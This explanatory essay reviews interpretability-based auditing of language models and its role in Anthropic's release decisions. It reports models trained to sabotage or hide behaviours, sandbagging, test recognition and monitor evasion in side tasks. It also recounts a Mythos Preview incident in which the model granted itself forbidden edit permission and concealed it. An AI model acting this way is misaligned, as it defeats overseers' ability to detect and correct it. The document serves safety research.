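Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to the agent winning the game. The human game had a similar result, but both results have the same weakness, because both kinds of tool are good at leading an auditor to the documents. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game it used to test it, and warns that the results may not be representative.

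Auditors can learn a lot from behaviour alone when a model's misbehaviour is overt. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage Anthropic's own work, mixed with two harmless versions. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher who reviewed the results correctly classified all five models within two hours. The tester's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, including explicit statements of intent, but left this out when it summarised thousands of conversations.

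The researcher missed nothing, so an interpretability tool could have added little. A tool can help more when a model conceals the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### AuditBench

With the 56 models in AuditBench, researchers could compare tools across many concealed flaws. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models. Two learned the behaviour from transcripts that demonstrated it, and two from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it.

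Sheshadri and colleagues then used two methods to train the models not to disclose their behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate replies that don't reveal the behaviour. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalises replies that do. The researchers report that before this step, models trained on documents disclosed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on transcripts on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

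The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The auditor ran 16 times on each target with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
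| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of a reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target is given raw text to continue, without the formatting that marks a conversation. The three best tools are all black-box methods, and all depended on the helper. An agent that had to write its own prompts did no better with these techniques than with ordinary chat.

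The results for white-box tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. The five tools were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into words as if they came from the last layer.

| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | White-box tools, on average, against chat alone |
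| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | SFT | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Transcripts | SFT | About 34% for both |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

On average, white-box tools helped with the easiest models and hindered auditing of the models that concealed their behaviour best. These averages understate how well the better tools did, because they include honesty steering, which made results worse everywhere. On the easiest models, activation oracles and the other kind of steering each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On the hardest models, which were trained on transcripts and then with KTO, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

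The sparse autoencoder's best case was a model with a bias against AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. The autoencoder showed features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it found the bias in 8 runs. But two of the black-box tools with helpers succeeded in 15 runs each, and the activation oracle in 14, so an auditor who already had those tools had little to gain from adding the autoencoder. In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no white-box tool helped. When the agent made the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

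Two features of the design favour the black-box tools. The helper ran scenarios in large batches, so it did far more testing than the chat-only agent. The autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens gave results only for fixed, generic prompts, so the agent couldn't use them to examine a reply it found suspicious. AuditBench is therefore a fair test of these tools as packaged, but a weaker test of what a skilled person could do with them. The scoring is also lenient for every tool, because it ignores the time a developer would lose on nine wrong guesses.

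### Evidence that the auditor doesn't use

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues used another model to check whether each tool's output, on its own, contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but still failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

Agents underused good tools. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available without a helper, the agent never used it. When the agent could force the opening words of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

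Noise also distracted agents from methods that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults. The behavioural tester had a similar effect. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents that read them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

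The last cause was that the agent failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. The autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Someone who already knows about the cheating can easily see why the feature matters, but the agent had to find that explanation among a very large number of possibilities.

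This gap also affects black-box tools, and better auditors might close it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect it to narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 was a modest choice of agent even when they ran the tests. Still, a demonstration in which an expert finds the feature that reveals a known flaw is poor evidence that the tool would improve a buyer's audits.

### When the model explains itself

A white-box tool can also look useful when it reveals only what the model would have disclosed if asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. If the purchasing assistant answers truthfully that it chose Ostrel because of the name, the auditor learns nothing new from a perfect probe for the Ostrel preference. A study would still report a large benefit if it compared the probe with a baseline in which the auditor never questioned the model.

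Pando separates the two by controlling what the model discloses. The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten named facts. Each copy followed its own hidden decision tree that used one to four of the facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a confident explanation that cited the wrong facts, and a third had no training in explanation.

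An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool. GPT-5.1 used this material to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 new cases. The score was the share of those cases in which the rule predicted the model's actual decision.

| What the agent saw | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
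| Plus the model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model was the best method when it answered truthfully. When it gave no answer or misled the agent, gradient attribution improved results by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points over using the ten decisions alone, and relevance patching, a refined version of it, did best. The other tools gave no reliable benefit.

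Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the record of decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much information the tool's output adds about the decision for someone who already has the record, the explanation and the new case. If it is zero, the best possible predictor does no better with the tool's output than without it, even if that output is informative by itself.

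The limit is loose when a tool adds only a little information. Adding 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits) would allow a gain of up to 5 percentage points, because √(½ × 0.005) = 0.05. The limit also applies to ideal predictors, which can ignore a useless tool. Real agents may do worse with one, as they did with honesty steering in AuditBench. They may also do better with a tool that adds no information in this sense, if it makes the information they already have easier to use.

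Gradients helped when the other tools didn't because they come close to showing which facts the decision depends on. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders mostly show what the model represents, and a model given "colour: red" represents the colour whether or not the colour affects the decision. For five of the facts in the car-buying task, the researchers measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores was explained by whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule. The share was about 56% for relevance patching, 19% for plain gradients and at most about 2% for the other tools. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation came simply from which fact was being scored.

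The gains are still modest. A simple program that knew the rules were decision trees, but never looked inside the model, scored close to relevance patching, with 77.1% when there was no explanation and 78.5% when the explanation was misleading. When the agent saw only three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching's advantage over the decisions alone rose to about 10 points, and it shrank as the agent saw more. The tool is therefore most useful to an auditor who can't run many tests, but a developer can usually run many on its own model. An AI research agent tried 78 ways to improve the auditor over about 25 hours and raised accuracy by only another 1–2 points.

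Gradients were better at finding which facts mattered than these accuracy figures suggest. On a 100-point measure of whether the agent named the right facts, relevance patching added 16.8 points when the model gave no explanation. Much of this gain didn't carry over to accuracy because the agent also had to work out the exact thresholds in the rule. An auditor who only wanted to know whether the supplier's name affects a recommendation wouldn't need the thresholds and might benefit more.

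### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Its method, CHIVE, starts with ordinary requests to a chatbot. The researchers collected 30 replies to each request. An investigating agent then picked out unexpected behaviour and edited the request to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 replies, the model wrongly described the function's results as falling between those two inputs. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 replies, so the names had caused the mistake.

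The researchers used thousands of such experiments as questions with known answers. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. The predictor either worked from the conversation alone or could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

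None of the tools improved predictions of which edits mattered. Predictions were scored by AUROC, which here is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to one that didn't. Guessing would score about 0.5. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder, 0.810 with the oracle and 0.808 with the natural language autoencoder. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse with two of them, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural language autoencoder. The result also held for a second target model, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. Some of the researchers had helped build the oracle and the natural language autoencoder, so they had little reason to want this result.

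The tools changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on roughly 8–16% of questions, but the good and bad changes cancelled out. In one case where the answer got worse, Gemma had chosen a channel on the streaming site Twitch that the user never mentioned, copying the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. Opus answered correctly without the tool, but the autoencoder's descriptions were full of famous streamers, so with the tool it concluded that the default setting didn't matter.

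Karvonen and colleagues checked whether the natural language autoencoder's descriptions identified a feature of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both, but made the causal link explicit for only 0.6% of the edits that affected the behaviour. Weaker hints of a link were common, but the predictor could already get nearly all the information in them from the conversation.

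The null result applies only to reading activations. The predictor couldn't change activations or edit the prompt, because editing the prompt would have amounted to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. This ruled out steering and switching features off, the step that linked the reward model features to the chocolate. The best achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

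The researchers add that their test is a stand-in, because anyone with access to the model could try the edit instead of predicting its result. Tools are most valuable for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Failure on the easier questions suggests that the tools may also fail on the harder ones, but doesn't prove it. The missing causes might be in the activations but require better tools to extract, or they might be visible only in the weights or circuits.

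Barez and colleagues cite this experiment when they write that current mechanistic tools bring agents no clear gains. That seems right for explaining a particular reply, but the claim is too broad, because AuditBench and Pando both found some gains in detecting planted flaws.

### Do planted flaws stand in for real ones?

All the gains so far come from models deliberately trained to be flawed. Training a model on one narrow subject can leave traces that real flaws might not leave. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues compared models' activations before and after such training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an agent that saw the differences identified the training subject much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

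Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) use a version of this comparison in *How to train your model organism* to check whether a planted flaw is too easy to find. They run the original and altered models on 10,000 ordinary web passages, average the difference in activations over the first five tokens, and translate the average into words. If the words reveal the planted flaw even though the passages are unrelated to it, the training has left an unnatural trace.

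Karvonen and colleagues think such traces explain why tools did well in earlier games and not in theirs. If a model has learned to keep a particular word secret, an auditor can look at the concepts active just before it replies and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. When Gemma misreads a function because of its input names, no concept stands out in this way, because the names are already in the prompt. This explanation also fits AuditBench, where white-box tools helped most with models trained on documents. It is still a hypothesis, because the two kinds of experiment also set different tasks, one to find an unknown preference and the other to predict the effect of an edit.

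Flawed models can also make tools look worse than they are. Szablewski and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in a small open model, using up to seven training recipes for each, and concluded that the recipe strongly affects what interpretability tools can find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their original abilities, with a correlation of 0.76 for general knowledge and 0.61 for the quality of ordinary chat. In one pair, both models showed a quirk about baking cakes 71% of the time, but one had begun to repeat itself in normal conversation. The logit lens revealed words related to the quirk more often in the undamaged model.

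Pando has the same problem. Wang and colleagues tested 80 of its models and found that their chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. Their written reasoning scored 47% on a measure of how closely it resembled the original's. Retraining with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies repaired much of the damage, and the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose abilities had recovered most. Some of the tools' failures in Pando may therefore have come from damaged models. But damage also weakens black-box methods, because a model that has lost the ability to explain itself gives an auditor less to work with, so repairing the models could help either the tools or the black-box methods.

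A result from a single training recipe is weak evidence, whether or not it favours the tools. AuditBench's overall pattern is more convincing because it covers a range of models, but they all started from one base model and had narrow training. Real flaws may develop gradually over a long and varied training process and leave fainter traces. CHIVE avoids planted flaws, but most of its behaviours are odd mistakes that the model has no tendency to hide. The most relevant test would use a flaw that is both natural and well hidden, but that is also where researchers are least likely to know the right answer.

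### Results that favour looking inside

Some results are positive, but most of them come from models with planted flaws. In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues compared black-box and white-box ways of extracting secrets from models trained not to reveal them. Karvonen and colleagues count this among the settings where interpretability tools gave a clear benefit. The result is good evidence that activations can contain information that a model's output doesn't disclose. However, a stray concept should be easiest to spot in a model trained to hide one particular secret.

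Natural language autoencoders may help an auditor think of an explanation. Anthropic's researchers published four cases in which this tool pointed to the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether it was possible to guess the causes without the tool. They described the four behaviours, but not the causes, to two older Claude models whose training predated the research. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models a little. Even so, an auditor could probably have made a short list of explanations without the tool, and would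 then have needed help choosing among them, which the tools failed to provide in CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are useful for generating ideas about a fine-tuned model's quirks, or for scanning many conversations for unusual internal descriptions.

The best results on AuditBench's hidden behaviours come from a different approach. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a known behaviour into each of many copies of a model. They then trained one small set of additional weights, the adapter, that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour in words. The adapter also worked on models that had acquired their behaviour in very different ways, including the AuditBench models, which had learned to hide theirs. It can also help detect customers who use encrypted data to train harmful behaviour into a model through a developer's fine-tuning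 service. Performance improved with larger models and more varied training examples.

This is a success for white-box access, though perhaps not for interpretability, since the auditor doesn't learn how the model produces the behaviour. The method also needs a family of models that share the same base, so it suits a developer checking many fine-tuned versions better than an auditor with one new model. As with the other successes on AuditBench, the behaviour it found had been planted in the model.

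*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes retraining a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and replies. In controlled settings, this exposed hidden behaviours even when the auditor didn't know what triggered them and the training examples didn't closely match them. The method could save an auditor a long search for a prompt that triggers the behaviour. The researchers haven't yet compared it with other ways of auditing, so it's unknown how much it improves on them, if at all.

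## What have interpretability findings changed in real release decisions?

Nobody can measure what share of a new model's flaws its auditors found, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of what its researchers saw and what it did next. Anthropic publishes a lot of this information in a system card for each major model and, since 2025, in risk reports that argue for its estimate of the overall risk.

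After an interpretability finding, a developer can change the model's training or the terms of its release, become more or less confident in a conclusion based mainly on other evidence, or publish the finding and do nothing else. Only changing the model or its release reduces harm directly, but a check that only adds confidence is still worth doing if a worse result would have stopped the release.

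### An argument without interpretability

In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by planting weaknesses in code or deliberately doing poor safety research. Anthropic argued that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide what it was doing, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. It judged the risk very low but not completely negligible.

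The evidence about goals came from well over a dozen behavioural tests and red-teaming techniques (attempts to provoke misbehaviour), and from hundreds of hours of manual testing. Anthropic did not use tools based on model internals "in any significant way".

The argument could rely on behavioural evidence because Opus 4 was bad at concealing what it was doing. One test gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and the model has to complete both without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 could write out its reasoning, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. If such a model had a hidden goal, it would probably reveal it at least once in hundreds of tests.

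Anthropic expected this argument to weaken as models improved, and hoped that interpretability would then give firmer assurance against models that deliberately undermine their tests. It also wrote that it would have wanted more evidence from inside the model if it had not already released a similar one. In effect, Anthropic planned to use interpretability once behaviour stopped being informative, which depends on the tools being good enough by then.

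### Steering against test recognition

Opus 4 showed clear signs of recognising that it was being tested in about 5% of conversations with Anthropic's automated auditor, and Anthropic saw little change in its behaviour when it did. While outsiders were still reviewing the pilot report, Anthropic found enough of this evaluation awareness in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, to flag it as a sign that future models might subvert their assessments. The pilot's conclusions don't cover either model.

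If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, but doesn't mention this, researchers can't tell from the transcript. They can investigate with steering, by subtracting a direction associated with recognising a test from the model's activations and comparing the results with a normal run.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of normal test runs and 6% of runs in which researchers steer it to suppress its recognition of the test. The increase suggests that the model misbehaved less when it recognised the test. Subtracting a large direction can also damage a model generally, so researchers need to check that subtracting unrelated directions of the same size doesn't have the same effect. If the rate stays at 1% under steering, either recognition made little difference or the steering failed to remove it.

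Anthropic used this method in its audit of Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved somewhat worse in some tests when the researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested, so the ordinary tests had made it look slightly better than it was. Behavioural testing could not easily have shown this, because the tester would have needed a version of each test that the model did not recognise as a test. Anthropic still released the model, so the finding changed its confidence in the test results but not its decision to release.

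By early 2026 the method was routine. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 called evaluation awareness the biggest challenge for the company's alignment assessments. Anthropic took steering directions from several sources and ran most of its important tests with and without them.

Steering was one of seven measures that Anthropic took to make its testing more realistic. The other six worked from outside the model. For example, Anthropic used the real system prompt and tools of Claude Code, its coding product, based some scenarios on high-stakes work inside the company, and filtered out simulated messages that looked fake. It also set up a small honeypot (a tempting chance to misbehave) based on a real research task. Anthropic cited all of these measures and data from real use when it concluded that it was managing the problem adequately "at the current level of capability".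 It is hard to say how much that conclusion depends on the steering.

Opus 4.6 was about as likely as its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to reason openly about whether it was being tested. Anthropic found that this had a moderate effect on behaviour, mainly on the model's willingness to go along with harmful requests. Interpretability, used alongside the tests, was one of three reasons Anthropic decided that the effect wasn't hiding important problems. The others were that it had improved the tests and watched the model in pilot deployments.

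### Thoughts that the model doesn't write down

Anthropic applied natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, to Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, pre-deployment audits with this tool showed that models often think far more than they express in their written reasoning. Some of what Opus 4.6 left out was recognition that it was being tested. Counting only a model's open remarks about testing misses this unstated recognition.

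This is the best evidence in Anthropic's record that a tool adds something new. Logs can't contain what a model never wrote, and questioning the model doesn't help much if it has an incentive to omit it. But this also means there is no transcript to check the tool against. A high rate of test recognition also doesn't show that recognition affects behavior, because a model could recognize every test and behave the same way regardless. The steering experiment addresses whether recognition affects behavior, so the two tools are more informative when used together.

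The risk from reasoning that a model doesn't write down depends on how complex that reasoning can be. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning is complete, but it defends a weaker claim, that a model can't do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. To test this, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.6's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, which suggests that the original wording carried no hidden information that the model needed. In another test, the model did slightly better on some problems when it received meaningless filler, such as "1 2 3", in place of reasoning, so it can do some useful computation without writing it down.

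Anthropic thinks this silent reasoning is too shallow for elaborate plans. Recognizing a test takes much less reasoning than planning sabotage, so a model could plausibly recognize tests silently well before it could plan sabotage silently. The paraphrase test therefore gives some reassurance about complex plots but almost none about test recognition, where the autoencoder can add the most.

### How much weight Anthropic gave the tools

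The Opus 4.6 sabotage report briefly describes exploratory interpretability work in which researchers spent several person-weeks investigating the model, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated agents. Anthropic considers it likely, though not certain, that this work would have caught a hidden goal active across many kinds of conversation. It does not think the work would have caught misalignment that appears only in situations the researchers didn't study. For example, they might well have noticed if the purchasing assistant favoured Ostrel in every order, but they would probably have missed it if the assistant did so only for hospital orders, unless they happened to look at those.

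The investigation is one of seven lines of evidence for Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals from its auditors. Another is that the model made too many ordinary mistakes, such as deleting files by accident, to keep up a deception across many tests. A third is the side-task test, in which Opus 4.6 finished the hidden task unnoticed only 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, although other recent models did so less often. Anthropic says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the question from those alone, and compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in people.

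Anthropic then assessed eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself outside the company or poisoning its successors' training data. For each, it rated how much protection came from the model's lack of inclination to do it, and how much from monitoring and similar safeguards. It rated lack of inclination as moderate or strong protection in all eight, and never below monitoring. Interpretability evidence is mainly about that inclination, so it supports the more important half of the argument, but it is only one source among many.

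The overall verdict on Opus 4.6 was that the risk was very low but not negligible, the same as for Opus 4, which was assessed without interpretability. The tools may still have made a difference, because Opus 4.6 was more capable and better at hiding things, so the same verdict may have needed more evidence.

The report's timing is a stronger reason to doubt that it influenced a release decision. Anthropic planned to publish it shortly after launching the model, so the report could at most justify a decision already made. Most of the tests behind it came before the release and could in principle have stopped the launch.

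Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the whole company and includes a section on interpretability. It also shows that some important judgements depend little on technical tests. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most automated tests of its ability to do AI research, so Anthropic based its conclusion about the risk from automated R&D mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

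### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an incident with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model added code to a file to give itself permission to edit something off limits, then removed the evidence, with a comment that presented the removal as harmless tidying. While it did this, features that researchers had labelled "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active.

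The added code and the clean-up were both in the log of the model's actions, so a careful reader would have been suspicious even without the tool. The features helped in judging whether the clean-up was deceptive or merely careless. This could make a developer more willing to act on an ambiguous log, and that willingness is the term *a* in the formula for reduced harm.

But the "concealment" feature could be active simply because concealment obviously describes what the model was doing, whatever caused it to do so. Suppressing the feature and checking whether the cover-up stopped would be a better test. The activity of two features is not enough to support the claim in Transformer's headline that the model knows it is breaking the rules.

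Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview reports that, in rare cases, earlier versions of the model actively obscured what they were doing. Anthropic still called the released version its best-aligned model to date. It judged the risk very low but higher than for previous models, mainly because Mythos Preview was more capable and worked with less supervision.

The document on Opus 4.6 had a separate section on interpretability, but this one does not. Anthropic considers whether an earlier model could have been misaligned but cautious enough to stay out of trouble for months. It thinks this is very unlikely and adds that it is "further reassured" by its limited white-box investigation of recent models.

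That reassurance applies to Mythos Preview only indirectly. The interpretability evidence in that passage supports the claim that earlier models were safe. Anthropic inferred that the new model was probably safe too, because it had trained that model in broadly similar ways. Anthropic gave this reasoning less weight than before because the jump in capability was larger.

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview to a small set of selected customers because of the model's skill at hacking. A capability test can establish that skill without examining the model's activations.

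### The August 2026 report

Four months later, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. People learned of those incidents from what models had done on real systems.

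Anthropic apparently made the change out of caution. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), writes that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz would have been inclined to say "medium", and notes that the labels have no strict definitions. Anthropic has used them loosely. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it had written that its overall assessment of alignment risk "remains" low, even though the general release of Fable 5 had opened new routes to harm. A change of label is therefore a poor measure of what any one kind of evidence contributed.

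The structure of the argument is more informative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown problems that appear only in particular ones. Anthropic breaks the risk from each into three factors:

risk = chance that the problem occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

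The central premise is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason, plan and act undetected by Anthropic's oversight. If they lack this ability, the absence of observed scheming is good evidence that little scheming occurs. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims also fail if models do have it.

Most of the evidence for the premise comes from tests in which models try to act covertly and do badly. Mowshowitz objects that a model good enough at deception might recognise these tests and fail on purpose, so they can't fully support the premise on their own, but adds that evidence from natural language autoencoders provides some reassurance. If the autoencoders detect test recognition at least roughly correctly, they can show whether a model that failed had recognised the test. This interpretability evidence is limited, but it addresses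 an important objection that more behavioural tests of the same kind would do less to resolve.

Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree about how far this reassurance goes. Anthropic holds that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessment, though it acknowledges in the report's limitations that this awareness may be more common than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks the effect would be much larger in the cases that matter, because a dangerously misaligned model has more reason than a harmless one to behave differently in a test. This is a good objection, since finding that test recognition made little difference to several well-behaved models is weak evidence of how much it would matter in a badly behaved one. Anyone relying on the steering and autoencoder results has to repeat the experiments on each new model and show that the methods still work there.

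Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to it. Anthropic's tools don't provide that full understanding, which the company suggests might come from powerful interpretability tools "that may not currently exist".

### The earlier decision to use a model internally

Anthropic uses its models internally before it releases them, and it thinks a substantial part of the catastrophic risk from sabotage comes from this internal use. A model used this way may have access to safety research, large amounts of computing power and the code that trains later models. For this kind of risk, the most important release decision may be the one to allow internal use, which may come weeks before the decision to release the model publicly.

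Interpretability has less to offer before internal deployment. Anthropic now holds a formal review at that stage, but Mowshowitz reports that it is much shorter than the later assessment and consists mostly of discussions among senior staff and others involved. The evidence comes mostly or entirely from earlier versions of the model. An investigation that takes several person-weeks would be hard to fit in unless researchers started during training and accepted that the model would change before they finished.

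Anthropic's only release decision so far about Model 2, which the August report covers, has been to use it internally. The company has no plan to release it. Mowshowitz guesses that the model is either too specialised for general use or too capable to release. Anthropic began with a limited deployment in places where it had better controls. This precaution doesn't require anyone to understand the model's internals, and it helps even if every assessment of the model's goals is wrong.

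Anthropic plans to give interpretability a more formal role. By the time its models can automate AI research, it intends to have systematic alignment assessments in place, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" and testing its auditing methods against deliberate attempts to defeat them. This may change little if "meaningfully" is read loosely, because the tools already appear in assessments and a developer could comply by continuing to include them.

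### What METR's reviews add

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these arguments. Its review of the 2025 pilot led to a more definite change than any interpretability finding described above. METR asked how Anthropic's training had affected Opus 4's written reasoning, and its questions revealed miscommunications within Anthropic on the subject. Some of the training had probably discouraged the model from writing down harmful information, which makes written reasoning less useful as evidence. Anthropic moved away from this practice in newer models and says its work with METR sped up some of the changes.

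METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second. METR saw an unredacted version of the report and other unpublished evidence. METR says its own measurements included estimates of how long a task the model can complete. These bear on whether the model could carry out sabotage, while interpretability is meant to help show whether it would try.

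METR's review of the August report had a narrower basis. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* is that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

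METR's endorsement of the risk level is weak evidence that the interpretability results are sound. A reviewer can agree with a conclusion while doubting some of the arguments for it, for example because other evidence supports it. Someone who reads only the developer's report, as in this kind of review, can judge whether an interpretability finding would support the conclusion if it were correct, but can't check whether the autoencoder described the activations accurately or whether the published examples are typical.

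### What did change training and release

Anthropic's documents describe many changes to models, products and risk estimates, along with the evidence behind them.

| Change | Evidence behind it |
| --- | --- |
| Measures to stop Opus 4 from adopting a deceptive persona found in published research transcripts | Manual exploration and automated behavioural tests of early versions |
| A revised system prompt to stop Opus 4 from encouraging delusions | Long simulated conversations, run after release |
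| Less training pressure on written reasoning in newer models | Questions from METR helped speed up the change |
| Changes to Claude Code to curb risky actions that Opus 4.6 took without permission | Behavioural tests and early internal use |
| Developers can no longer write the opening of a reply for Opus 4.6 to continue | Misuse of this feature in earlier models |
| Corrections to training tasks for Mythos Preview, some of which could have rewarded cheating | A review of the tasks before training |
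| Limited release of Mythos Preview | Its hacking ability |
| Misalignment risk raised to "low" in August 2026 | Cybersecurity incidents |

None of these changes began with a finding from inside a model. The list may undercount the tools' influence, because an interpretability result could contribute to a decision without being credited, and Anthropic redacts parts of its reports. The list also includes some faults that were easy to see without interpretability tools, such as a coding assistant sending an email without permission.

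The case of the model that answered in Russian comes closest to a finding that changes training. The autoencoder pointed towards faulty training examples, which a developer can correct. The odd behaviour was already obvious, so the tool helped only with the diagnosis, and its value depends on how much time it saved or how much it improved the repair.

Most of the findings about test recognition belong in the group that changed confidence. The concealment features in Mythos Preview are harder to classify. They made an account of misconduct more convincing, but the risk update bases its case on the model's behavior and capabilities. On the public record, the features are therefore closest to a finding that Anthropic only reported.

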